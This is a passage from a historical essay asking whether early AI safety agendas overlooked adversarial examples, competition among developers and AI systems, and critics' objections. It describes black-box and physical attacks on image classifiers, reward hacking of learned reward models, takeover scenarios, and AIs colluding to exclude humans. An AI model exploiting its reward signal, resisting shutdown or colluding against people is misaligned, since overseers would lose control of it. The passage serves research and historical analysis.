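In the same month, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) reported in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that they had generated images from scratch instead of altering real pictures. Their procedure, modelled on evolution, repeatedly changed an image at random and kept the new version if the network was more confident than before that it belonged to some category.

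The researchers had hoped to evolve recognisable pictures. On MNIST they got static, which the network classified as particular digits with 99.99% confidence after fewer than 50 generations. On ImageNet, static reached a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 categories after 20,000 generations, although 45 categories reached 99%. Images built from regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The image classified as a starfish had the blue of the sea and the orange of the animal, but no starfish. The network had apparently learned which features distinguish one category from another, and nothing required those features to form a whole object.

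Retraining gave mixed results. The researchers added a category for fooling images, retrained the network, bred new images to fool it and repeated the cycle. Fifteen rounds did not protect the MNIST network. On ImageNet, a single round reduced the network's median confidence in newly bred images from 88.1% to 11.7%, possibly because the bred patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

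Nguyen and colleagues also imagined people defeating security cameras that rely on face or voice recognition, or using web page backgrounds to mislead image search engines. They mentioned driverless cars as a safety-critical industry where such tricks could do serious harm.

### Two reassurances that failed in 2016

At the start of 2016 there were still two good reasons not to worry much about attackers. An attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient, and companies keep those weights secret. And all the published attacks on neural networks changed the image file itself, which someone standing in front of a camera can't do.

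In February 2016, Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an attacker could fool a remote model by submitting inputs and seeing only the labels it returned. The attacker used those labels to train an imitation of the model, then built adversarial examples against the imitation, relying on the two models to make similar mistakes. The researchers tested this on a network that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted for them, and it misclassified 84.24% of the altered images. In May, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the approach to other kinds of classifier and more commercial platforms. The 2017 conference version of the February paper gives error rates of 96.19% for a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google. The researchers informed all three companies.

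Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested the second reason in July, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They altered ImageNet pictures to fool Google's Inception v3 classifier, printed them on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone and ran the classifier on the photographs. They held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light so that small variations in angle and distance could disrupt the effect. Each run used 102 randomly chosen pictures. The table shows how often the classifier's first guess was right when the researchers could change each pixel by up to 16 steps out of 255.

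| How the researchers altered the pictures | Unaltered, photographed | Altered, original file | Altered, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| The same method in many small steps | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small steps towards the least likely label | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The crudest method worked as well on the printed and photographed images as on the original files. The most refined method, which had been almost perfect on the original files, lost most of its effectiveness because printing and photographing destroyed its subtle patterns. A reader in 2016 could still have found the last row fairly reassuring, although Kurakin and colleagues had not tried to adapt their images to the camera and pointed out that an attacker who did should do better.

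### What the agendas did with this research

*Concrete Problems* appeared in June 2016, before the printing experiment but after the other papers. Its authors knew of the research. They cite the papers by Szegedy, Goodfellow, Nguyen and Papernot, and thank Goodfellow and Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the 2013 paper.

Amodei and colleagues apply the two earliest papers in a new way. A designer can't write a formula for "the office is clean", so a future robot may get its reward from a neural network trained to rate how clean an office is. The robot will then look for whatever the network scores highest. If pictures that fool a classifier lie close to almost every ordinary picture, the robot may find something that the network rates as spotless and a person would not. This can happen without a human attacker, because the robot is already searching for high scores. They add that a learned reward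 with a great many inputs is vulnerable if it has abnormally high values in even one direction, which fits the linear explanation well.

This was a real insight, since Szegedy and Goodfellow had studied classifiers and neither of their papers discusses an agent that pursues a learned reward. But Amodei and colleagues say very little about the idea. They list it as one of six causes of reward hacking, and they list "counterexample resistance" (adversarial training, different architectures, or networks that track uncertainty about their weights) as one of ten remedies. The experiments they suggest for reward hacking involve agents that tamper with their own perceptions, and none of them tests an agent against a learned judge.

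*Concrete Problems* cites the papers by Nguyen and Papernot only as background on security, a topic it explicitly excludes. That 
suits Papernot's paper better than Nguyen's, much of which isn't about malicious attacks. Nguyen's paper shows networks giving near-certain answers about inputs unlike anything in their training, which is almost exactly the failure *Concrete Problems* describes under distributional shift. Its section on that problem cites none of the four papers.

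The omission matters because the remedies in that section fit adversarial examples badly. One remedy is to reweight the training examples by p*(x)/p₀(x). The assumption behind it holds here, since a slightly altered photograph of a lion is still a photograph of a lion. But if altered pictures practically never occur in the training data, there is nothing to give extra weight to. Anyone who had compared Goodfellow's results with this formula would have seen the difficulty.

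Taylor and colleagues made that connection a month later. When discussing systems that should notice ambiguity and ask a human, they cite Goodfellow and Nguyen for the observation that neural networks are badly overconfident. They also go further into the problem of learned goals when they discuss conservative concepts. Suppose a system learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples and 10,000 counterexamples, and then has to make the object it most confidently classifies as a screwdriver. It may well produce something bizarre, because it is searching for the very cases its training did not cover.

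They doubt that adversarial training will fix this, because people may find it hard to label the odd objects correctly, and because even after a network has learned from many adversarial examples, more remain to be found. They also suggest compressing each object to its most important features before comparing it with the examples, but the network that does the compressing might have adversarial examples too.

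Taylor and colleagues mention human opponents only briefly. They imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks after hearing about the American tank classifier, compare this with spammers who adapt to spam filters, and refer readers to the field of adversarial machine learning.

### Missed, or heard and read narrowly?

Both 2016 agendas cited the research on adversarial examples, drew a conclusion that the original papers had not drawn, and proposed some work on the problem. It is fairer to say that these safety researchers read the research narrowly than that they missed it. Both agendas treated it mainly as evidence about machines that exploit their own learned goals, and neither proposed to study people who set out to fool a machine.

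A division of labour that was reasonable at the time explains much of this. According to Kurakin and colleagues, researchers had studied opponents who manipulate a classifier's inputs since at least 2004. Spam filters and malware detectors were familiar targets. Amodei and colleagues could assume that others would continue this work.

The line that *Concrete Problems* draws between accidents and attacks doesn't hold in its own examples. The paper discusses safety checks that depend on a learned component, such as a vehicle's judgment that the route ahead is clear, and warns that these checks may fail silently when the data are unfamiliar. Papernot's paper had made it plain that outsiders could produce such data on purpose, even for a model they couldn't inspect. The component fails in the same way whether the data arise by chance or someone produces them deliberately. Users who corrupt the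 data that a system learns from also blur the line. A critic in June 2016 could have made this objection using only papers that *Concrete Problems* cites. It is a good objection to where the paper draws the line, but much weaker evidence of an oversight.

The agendas of 2014 and 2015 made less use of the research. The one by Soares and Fallenstein has the better excuse, because it came out in the same month as the papers by Goodfellow and Nguyen, so only the 2013 paper could fairly have influenced it. Its six topics do not include fooled classifiers. They arguably should have come up under value learning, because a system that learns human wishes from examples may learn them as badly as AlexNet learned to recognize ostriches. But that argument connects two separate lines of work, which was much harder to do then than it is now. The agenda's rule against crowded subjects was also a reason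 to leave the topic out, since by December 2014 Goodfellow could already name two other groups trying to build resistant models.

Russell and colleagues have less excuse for omitting adversarial examples. By the time the magazine text of their agenda appeared, the 2013 paper was two years old and the other two were a year old. The subject would have fit the agenda, which includes the question of how to prevent manipulation by outsiders and discusses self-driving cars, a possible target Nguyen had mentioned. One sentence on fooled classifiers would have turned a general heading into a research problem. This is the strongest case of a foreseeable omission that the adversarial-example research provides, but it is a modest one because the agenda covers the broader concern and treats most of its subjects just as briefly.

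### How long the weakness lasted

An informed reader in mid-2016 also had some reason to expect the problem to go away. Adversarial training had removed about four fifths of the errors at the first serious attempt. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that a large enough network can in principle represent a function that resists small changes, so the defect seemed to come from how people trained networks, not from what networks could do. On that view, one remedy among ten gave the problem about the right amount of attention.

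In October 2016, three months after the last agenda, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single nearly invisible pattern, added to natural images, made a leading network misclassify most of them. An attacker therefore didn't need to tailor the change to each picture. The same pattern also worked well on other networks.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) returned to the printing experiment eight years later, with a newer phone and equally small changes to the pixels. When the researchers ignored the printer and camera, the distortions of printing erased the changes and the classifier identified the pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero in many cases once they accounted for those distortions, as Kurakin and colleagues had predicted for an attacker who allowed for the camera.

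Image classifiers still had this weakness in November 2024, almost eleven years after its discovery, and researchers had not agreed on its cause. Experiments on printed photographs can't show how far the language models and agents of 2025 and 2026 share it. It matters more for the agendas that Taylor and colleagues' doubts about adversarial training held up better than the optimism its first results encouraged.

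## Did economists warn of a world with many competing AI systems?

Most of the technical problems in the four agendas involve one AI system and the people responsible for it. The agendas contain very little about a future in which rival companies or countries run powerful AI systems that compete, trade and bargain with one another. Writers call this a multipolar scenario. The alternative is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

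Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years in AI research, was the leading advocate of the multipolar view. When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he complained that Bostrom wrote at length about controlling a suddenly dominant machine but hardly argued that one would appear.

### Why Hanson doubted that one project could take over

Hanson used "intelligence" to mean average ability across a great many mental tasks. He argued that most tasks, including improving software, draw on many specialised parts, or modules. A system that innovated better than everyone else would therefore need better versions of thousands of modules, and no single discovery could supply them all. He also doubted that a much better overall design would get round this, because in his years as a researcher he had never seen one reasonable design beat another by a huge margin.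 He thought that most progress came from details and cheaper hardware.

The rest of Hanson's argument is economic. People all over the world improve software and usually sell access to their improvements. A project that keeps its inventions secret stops rivals from building on them but loses the sales that would fund its growth. Better software does help people write better software, but Hanson expected outsiders to benefit from this nearly as much as insiders. To take over the world, a project with a tiny share of the world's resources would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, and he saw nothing that would enable it to do so. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and imagining a blacksmith who forges one and orders the town to bow to it.

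The weakest step is the claim that outsiders would benefit nearly as much as insiders. In Bostrom's scenario, the system eventually makes most of its own improvements, and if its owners don't share it, nobody else has a system that is equally good at this work. Hanson allowed an exception for brain emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of particular human brains. An em that almost works is of little use, so whoever finished the first one might gain a great deal at once.

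*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, included a dissent by Paul Christiano. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. When one reader objected that the team could seize armies or steal wealth instead of producing it, Christiano answered that a dominant firm was more likely to have its own assets confiscated. He did agree with Bostrom that a very fast jump, especially a surprising one, could put one group in charge.

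Hanson's evidence was mostly historical. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he noted that the best locomotives since about 1800 had improved in many small steps and a few larger ones. This is decent evidence about how technology improves when people do the inventing, but the dispute is about what happens when machines do it.

### What Bostrom expected, and what he wrote about the alternative

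Bostrom's case depends on the gap between the leading project and the next one. According to Grace, that gap was between a few months and a few years in the historical examples Bostrom examined. If capability doubles every D months and a rival is L months behind on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). With a lag of six months, that factor is 1.4 if capability doubles every year, 64 if it doubles every month, and about 67 million if it doubles every week. So an ordinary lead could become decisive if progress sped up enough.

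Bostrom also gave reasons to expect a singleton that don't depend on a sudden jump. He pointed to a long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, and suggested that better surveillance could help a singleton form and last. Support for one might also grow if people needed it to prevent arms races. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, but he used the word broadly enough to include a democratic world republic, and a singleton could contain many independent agents with different goals. He also warned that if a singleton went bad, a whole civilisation would go bad with it.

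*Superintelligence* has a chapter on multipolar scenarios. *Superintelligence 17*, a later post from the same reading group, summarises the first part of that chapter. According to the post, predicting such a scenario also requires knowing how the agents in it interact. If machines can cheaply replace people, wages fall to about the price of the machines, possibly below what a person needs to live. The owners of capital then receive all the income. If new digital minds can draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers probably grow until the resources run short.

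All four agendas cite this book, from which a reader in 2014 could have learned that a multipolar world was possible and that studying it required something that studying a single AI did not. In a message to an online discussion, Bostrom (1998) had already contrasted the singleton hypothesis with a paper by Hanson in which competing colonists waste the resources of space.

### The debate that MIRI published

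Hanson had made most of these arguments in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher who later co-wrote one of the 2016 agendas. Their blog posts became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very rapidly.

In a post of 5 December 2008, Hanson separated two worries that people were conflating. "Project friendliness" was about whether the race to build AI would create winners and losers, and how the winners would treat the losers. "Product friendliness" was about whether the machines would cooperate with their creators or rebel. He asked which was the main concern, and Yudkowsky chose product friendliness without hesitation. Yudkowsky later explained that the social side was also part of the problem, but that only the mathematics of building a safe AI looked impossible.

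Six years before the first agenda, an economist described competition between projects as a separate subject, and Yudkowsky, who was later an author of an agenda, gave a reason for putting it second. This exchange comes close to showing that the omission was deliberate, though it may still have been a mistake.

Hanson did not present the race as very dangerous, though. He wrote that the inequality a race creates is usually moderate and tolerable, and that projects could reduce it by joining together, sharing information or buying shares in each other. He warned more sharply, in a post called "Total Tech Wars", that people can frame any new technology as a fight to the finish, and that the fight becomes real once a substantial group believes in it. Yudkowsky replied that this could be true of some technologies, but that AI was likely to give one party the option of taking over regardless of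 how people talked about it.

The most specific fear about a world with many AIs came from Yudkowsky. Hanson had argued that purely selfish agents could sustain a global economy, though policing it would cost somewhat more. Yudkowsky answered that AIs able to inspect each other's source code would cooperate so well that they could easily agree to exclude humans from their legal systems. Hanson thought that future beings would probably respect limited property rights to keep the peace among themselves, which would leave even unproductive humans with a tiny but sufficient share of an enormous income. Their disagreement raised a good research problem, but none of the four agendas includes it.

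Hanson applied ordinary economics to unusual agents. He joked that economists already assume people are selfish, make no mistakes and live forever, so their models usually don't distinguish AIs from humans. The interesting work lies in the differences, since AIs could copy themselves, keep backups, run at different speeds, trade parts of their minds, or show others their inner workings to prove that they would keep a promise. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies this approach to a society of ems and works out how competition among cheaply copied minds would affect their work, wages and way of life. It describes a multipolar world in detail, but it came out only shortly before *Concrete Problems*, and much of it does not apply to trained software because its subject is copied human minds.

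Other economists who sided with Hanson offered safety researchers less. Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2013), agreed that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places at once. But he gave no warnings, and he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

### A model of the race

The clearest warning about competition came from people close to the agendas. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, October 2013) modelled a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

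A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal:

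s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams take full precautions. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. More teams or more enmity reduces safety, while a larger μ increases it because skill then counts for more than corner-cutting.

The paper also has formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the probability of disaster under the three sets of formulas when μ = 2, which makes dropping every precaution worth half the full range of capability.

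| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The surprising result is that the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival just behind tries to stay ahead by taking fewer precautions. But adding teams makes a disaster less likely when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

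The percentages are not forecasts, because they follow from invented inputs. The mechanism has some experimental support from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also a growing private risk. The results suggested that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind led to unsafe choices, in addition to the players' own taste for risk. People playing a game are very different from companies with boards and regulators, but the experiment suggests that rivalry can lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

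The race model meets most of the criteria for a good warning. It appeared 14 months before the first agenda, and it describes a mechanism. MIRI certainly knew of the paper, because it announced it on its website and noted that Carl Shulman had contributed to it while a research fellow there. Bostrom, the paper's second author, was the leading advocate of the singleton view.

It is less clear what a technical agenda should have included in response to the race. Armstrong and colleagues mainly recommend building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims, which is work for diplomats and managers. They also make a suggestion that engineers could follow, which is to favour lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage. A safety method that took almost no extra time or money would have that effect, so the agendas may have helped with the race indirectly. None of them aimed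 to find out which methods developers would keep using under competitive pressure.

The model also does not cover a multipolar world. It assumes that the first AI is so powerful that finishing second hardly matters, so it includes no bargaining between AI systems.

### Jobs are a different worry

The most widely heard economists on AI at the time wrote about its effects on work. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee warned in *The Second Machine Age* (2014) that digital technology could make society richer while leaving many workers behind. Tyler Cowen, whom *Superintelligence 17* quotes, was more hopeful. He expected smart machines to keep complementing human labour, and the people who worked best with them to grow rich and employ many of the others.

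The labour economists disagreed about who earns what when firms use machines as tools. Their dispute did not involve machines that make deals, or whether one company's AI would keep a promise to another's. *Research Priorities* covers the economists' concerns about earnings and *Concrete Problems* names them, so their warnings reveal no oversight in either paper. The two MIRI agendas dealt only with technical alignment.

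### Did Hanson name what was missing?

The technical agendas largely left out how rivalry between developers affects the care they take. They also gave little attention to how AI systems with different owners would treat each other and the people around them, including how they would bargain, make threats and keep agreements. Soares and Fallenstein touched on both subjects, but neither appears in the two 2016 agendas.

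Hanson's 2014 argument does not fill this gap. He argued that one project would not suddenly take over, so a researcher who agreed would have dropped an assumption but had no new problem to work on. If anything, the argument was a reason to do less. In 2008 Hanson had said that he approved of Yudkowsky's planning for a takeover and objected only that the scenario might draw too much attention from others. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, partly because he thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

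Hanson's 2008 posts come much closer. They name competition between projects as a subject and list possible market behaviours of AIs that a researcher could have modelled. MIRI published the posts, and Hanson was a research associate at the Oxford institute where Bostrom worked, so MIRI's researchers could hardly have missed him. But he described a world of many AIs mainly as a likely and bearable future, and the people who expected it to go badly were mostly on the other side of the debate.

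An informed reader in 2014 could still have had two reasons for leaving competition out of a safety agenda. If AI advanced as quickly as Bostrom expected, only the first system would matter, and the whole task was to make it safe. If it advanced as gradually as Hanson expected, markets, courts and competition law would have time to adapt, as they had to earlier technologies. Neither side dwelt on the dangerous case between these, in which AI arrives too gradually for one project to win outright but too fast for institutions to keep up. Christiano later argued that developers have an incentive to break agreements to be cautious, a point that belongs to this middle case.

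The omission of rivalry between developers was therefore foreseeable, and people in MIRI's circle had foreseen it. There is weaker evidence that the omission of interaction between AI systems was foreseeable. Bostrom's chapter and the 2008 debate had drawn attention to the subject, but nobody had yet turned it into a list of problems that an engineer could start on.

### What competition in 2026 can settle

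In 2026 several companies in the United States and China compete near the frontier of AI, and no project has pulled well ahead of the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. The concern about rivalry no longer depends on a theory of takeover. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing endangers the racer too and makes opponents more likely to race. It says the opposing view gets the payoffs wrong by treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing, whatever the other does.

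This looks more like Hanson's world than Bostrom's and should shift opinion somewhat towards Hanson. It does not refute Bostrom, who expected rivals to be a few months or years behind the leader before the decisive acceleration. In the draft *The Polarity Problem*, the outcome depends on how quickly the first power-seeking AI gains power relative to how soon a second one appears. A close race among today's companies shows that the lag is short, but not how fast capability will grow once AI systems do most of the research. A singleton could also form much later, or by treaty between rivals.

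Better evidence would come from tracking the gap between the leading company and its followers as AI takes over more of their research. If Hanson is right, the followers should keep pace, because they will have similar tools and will learn from the leader. A lead that kept widening, even though the followers had plenty of money and computing power, would support Bostrom's view.

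## What did computer scientists who doubted superintelligence say was missing?

Hanson accepted that machines might one day far outdo people, and argued about how it would happen. Many computer scientists doubted that superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, was worth worrying about at all. Some of them said there was no problem yet. If they were right, the agendas were premature, but not necessarily incomplete. Others said that Bostrom and his readers were worried about the wrong problem. Their objection is relevant to omissions because we can check whether the agendas covered the problems they raised instead.

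### "There is no problem yet"

The best-known statement that worry about superintelligence was premature came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a February 2015 interview, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a terrible problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could usefully work on it now. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation programs had read nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people did. Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the comparison a year later and added that he didn't object to committees on the subject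 but didn't want to be on one.

Ng's argument was partly about tractability, which Soares and Fallenstein also required of their topics. He said he didn't know how to work productively on something so far away. That was a fair challenge in early 2015. Amodei and colleagues answered it sixteen months later by proposing experiments that people could run on the learning agents of the time. In one, an agent has to move a block through a room full of vases, and researchers test whether it learns to avoid the vases without being told to.

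Ng said in his interview that he worried more about machines displacing workers faster than industrialisation had. Russell and colleagues open their agenda with that subject, so Ng did not identify a gap there.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* on Robohub in 2014, a month before the first agenda came out. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that a malevolent machine would need both intentions and a deep understanding of people. Deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) could tell pictures of cats from other pictures, but it didn't give a machine any idea of what a cat is, or any wants or intentions. With spectacular luck, he wrote, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard in 30 years.

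His example was the Roomba. When its sensor picks up dirt rattling in the suction system, it circles over the spot until the rattling dies down. It doesn't know that people or houses exist. That is a good reason not to expect malice from a Roomba, but the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner in *Research Priorities* can fail without malice. If anything, a machine that doesn't know what its owners want is more likely to fail in that way.

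People who wanted more safety research gave the same answer at the time. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) argued that the danger was AI destroying humanity as a side effect, not a machine suddenly waking up and wanting to kill. Both writers expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but they wanted work to start early because they thought the research and coordination would take several decades.

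Brooks's estimate of "centuries" is also hard to reconcile with his own evidence. He cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, which found that experts did no better than amateurs and that people tended to place its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead. He concluded that everyone was guessing, which would make his own estimate a guess too.

### A survey about dates

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, said that the dystopian view confuses intelligence with autonomy, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). The agendas mostly agree that the two are different. Amodei and colleagues list the trend towards more autonomous systems as a separate reason to expect accidents. Etzioni also predicted that if AI ever turned evil, it would be hundreds of years from now, and he told GeekWire that an asteroid was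 more likely to wipe out life.

In March 2016 the AAAI, a society of AI researchers, sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it included Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and had one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) answered.

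| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He counted everything after 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so reported that 92% of the fellows put superintelligence there. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes some of their comments, including "Centuries most likely. But not never."

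One of the 54 people who answered "more than 25 years" was Stuart Russell, the first author of *Research Priorities*. In a reply titled *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that the survey covered only when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had never claimed it was near, and he thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell observed that the same figures could have supported a headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They also asked whether people should ignore climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

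They are right that Etzioni's survey doesn't show who was worried, since one category includes both Russell and people who expect superintelligence to take centuries. Their own evidence of worry is weaker than it sounds, though. In Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad", but "on balance bad" falls far short of extinction. Etzioni replied that he and his critics agreed on judging the risk from data, and he apologised for quoting an AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

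None of this could have changed the agendas, because the last of them had come out two months earlier. But Russell and colleagues had already answered the argument that very capable AI was too far off to worry about. They wrote that even a small chance of such AI justified some safety research, as long as the chance wasn't negligible, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. For support, they quoted an older paper by Etzioni himself and Daniel Weld, which argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could credibly make them safe.

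### Davis and the difficulty of ethics

Ernest Davis of New York University agreed that a general AI could be dangerous, but thought that Bostrom had misjudged which part of the problem was difficult. Davis (2014) reviewed Bostrom's book that October in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*. He called its opening chapters the best survey he had seen of the routes to superhuman intelligence, but argued against four assumptions in the rest of the book.

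Davis wrote that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, assumes that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power, and ends up with a machine that is virtually omnipotent. Davis replied that a faster machine only saves time, since a machine that is ten times slower can do the same things if you wait ten times as long. He also noted that elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio used elephants and whales to make a similar point in 2015, suggesting that research might run into a wall of complexity.

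The fourth assumption is that ethics is especially hard to give to a computer. Davis thought it was one of the easier problems in AI. A machine that manipulates people as well as Bostrom imagines must understand what they consider moral, and Davis couldn't see what would then stop engineers from making it follow that morality. He proposed choosing some admirable people who are dead, so that the machine can't manipulate them, and forbidding it to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He preferred this to letting a machine search for some truer morality, because the machine might conclude that humanity should be eliminated, and he wrote that he would have felt safer with a superintelligence that had the morals of 1700.

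Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI on 6 February 2015 in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He called the review one of the more substantive critiques he had seen, but said that Davis was attacking stronger claims than Bostrom makes. According to Bensinger, Bostrom never says that intelligence can be infinite, that it brings omnipotence or that general AI is easy to build. He argued that people have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being omnipotent. He added that a group of artificial scientists who thought a million times faster than humans could do about 115 years' worth of thinking in an hour, though they might still have to wait for somebody to build a particle accelerator.

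Readers disagreed about whether Davis had been unfair. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, found no significant misrepresentation. Bensinger seems right about omnipotence but is less convincing about the single scale of intelligence. He points out that Bostrom called his equations illustrations, but Davis had expected that defence and argued that the conclusion of a fast takeoff depends on the simplification anyway. Bensinger's better reply is an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers that doesn't need such a scale. If machines can write better programs than we can, and the improved machines write better ones still, programming ability may grow rapidly, and other abilities may follow.

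On ethics, Bensinger replied that a machine, like a person, can understand someone's motives without coming to share them. Engineers who want to install Davis's rule before the machine is clever also have to define "admirable people" and "disapprove" in code themselves. If they wait until the machine can work out what those terms mean, they are already relying on a powerful system without the rule. This doesn't prove that the rule would fail, but it shows why someone would have to research it.

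Most of what Davis recommended was already in the agendas or soon would be. He wanted an off switch that the machine can't block, and thought this could be "very easily done" by hiding a device inside the robot. But Soares and Fallenstein expected it to be hard to build machines that accept shutdown, so they devoted a whole topic to the problem. Davis's committee of the dead resembles an item in the 2016 list by Taylor and colleagues, who wanted to study systems that do what a trusted person would do.

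Davis had no objection to stopping AI research far short of human intelligence with rules modelled on the Asilomar guidelines, which biologists had adopted for work with recombinant DNA. None of the four agendas proposes such a limit or suggests studying how one might work. But Davis gave the idea two sentences and added that it wouldn't affect any research for the foreseeable future, so a reader had little reason to treat it as urgent.

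### Lawrence and the missing data

Neil Lawrence, then a professor of machine learning at the University of Sheffield, made the fullest case that Bostrom had picked the wrong problem. In a review he posted in May 2016, he wrote that his own fears about machine learning were immediate. He thought Bostrom's doomsday might distract people from them.

Lawrence found the omission of data the most ironic. In his account, researchers had the methods for neural networks in the 1990s, but not enough data for them to perform well. The recent successes came from more data and more computing power, not from a clever new idea. Much of the data is personal, and with enough of it a machine can anticipate what people will do by scaling up quite simple techniques. It can therefore change their society without being more intelligent than they are. Lawrence also saw an opportunity, because a society that reforms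 its rules on data gains some control over how AI develops.

This complaint about the book is fair, but it applies to some of the four agendas more than others. Russell and colleagues credit AI's recent successes to data and processing power, along with better theory. They ask how machines that can interpret emails, phone lines and surveillance cameras will affect the right to privacy. They also mention software that learns to predict human behaviour, but they discuss it as a disruption to markets such as insurance and finance. They don't ask who should control the data behind those predictions. The two MIRI agendas don't discuss personal data.

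Amodei and colleagues name privacy as a concern but leave it to others. They also write that systems which only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, typically have limited potential for harm compared with systems that control, say, an industrial process. Lawrence's review directly disputes this judgement. His main point was that a program can have large effects on people merely by predicting them well. Amodei and colleagues do discuss advertising software, but they worry about a feedback loop in which popular adverts appear in larger type, attract more clicks and so look more useful than they are. A program that predicts its users perfectly and does exactly what the advertiser wants does not count as an accident under their definition. Leaving out Lawrence's problem was therefore a choice about scope, which is easier to excuse than the remark about recommendations.

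If scaling up known methods with more data and computing power had produced the successes so far, as Lawrence thought, it might also produce much more capable systems, even without a new theory of intelligence. Those systems could have all the problems that Bostrom described. Lawrence thought that intelligence would level off somewhere, and he agreed that this was probably far above the human level. But he did not argue that safety researchers should therefore study neural networks.

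### One final goal, and no doubts

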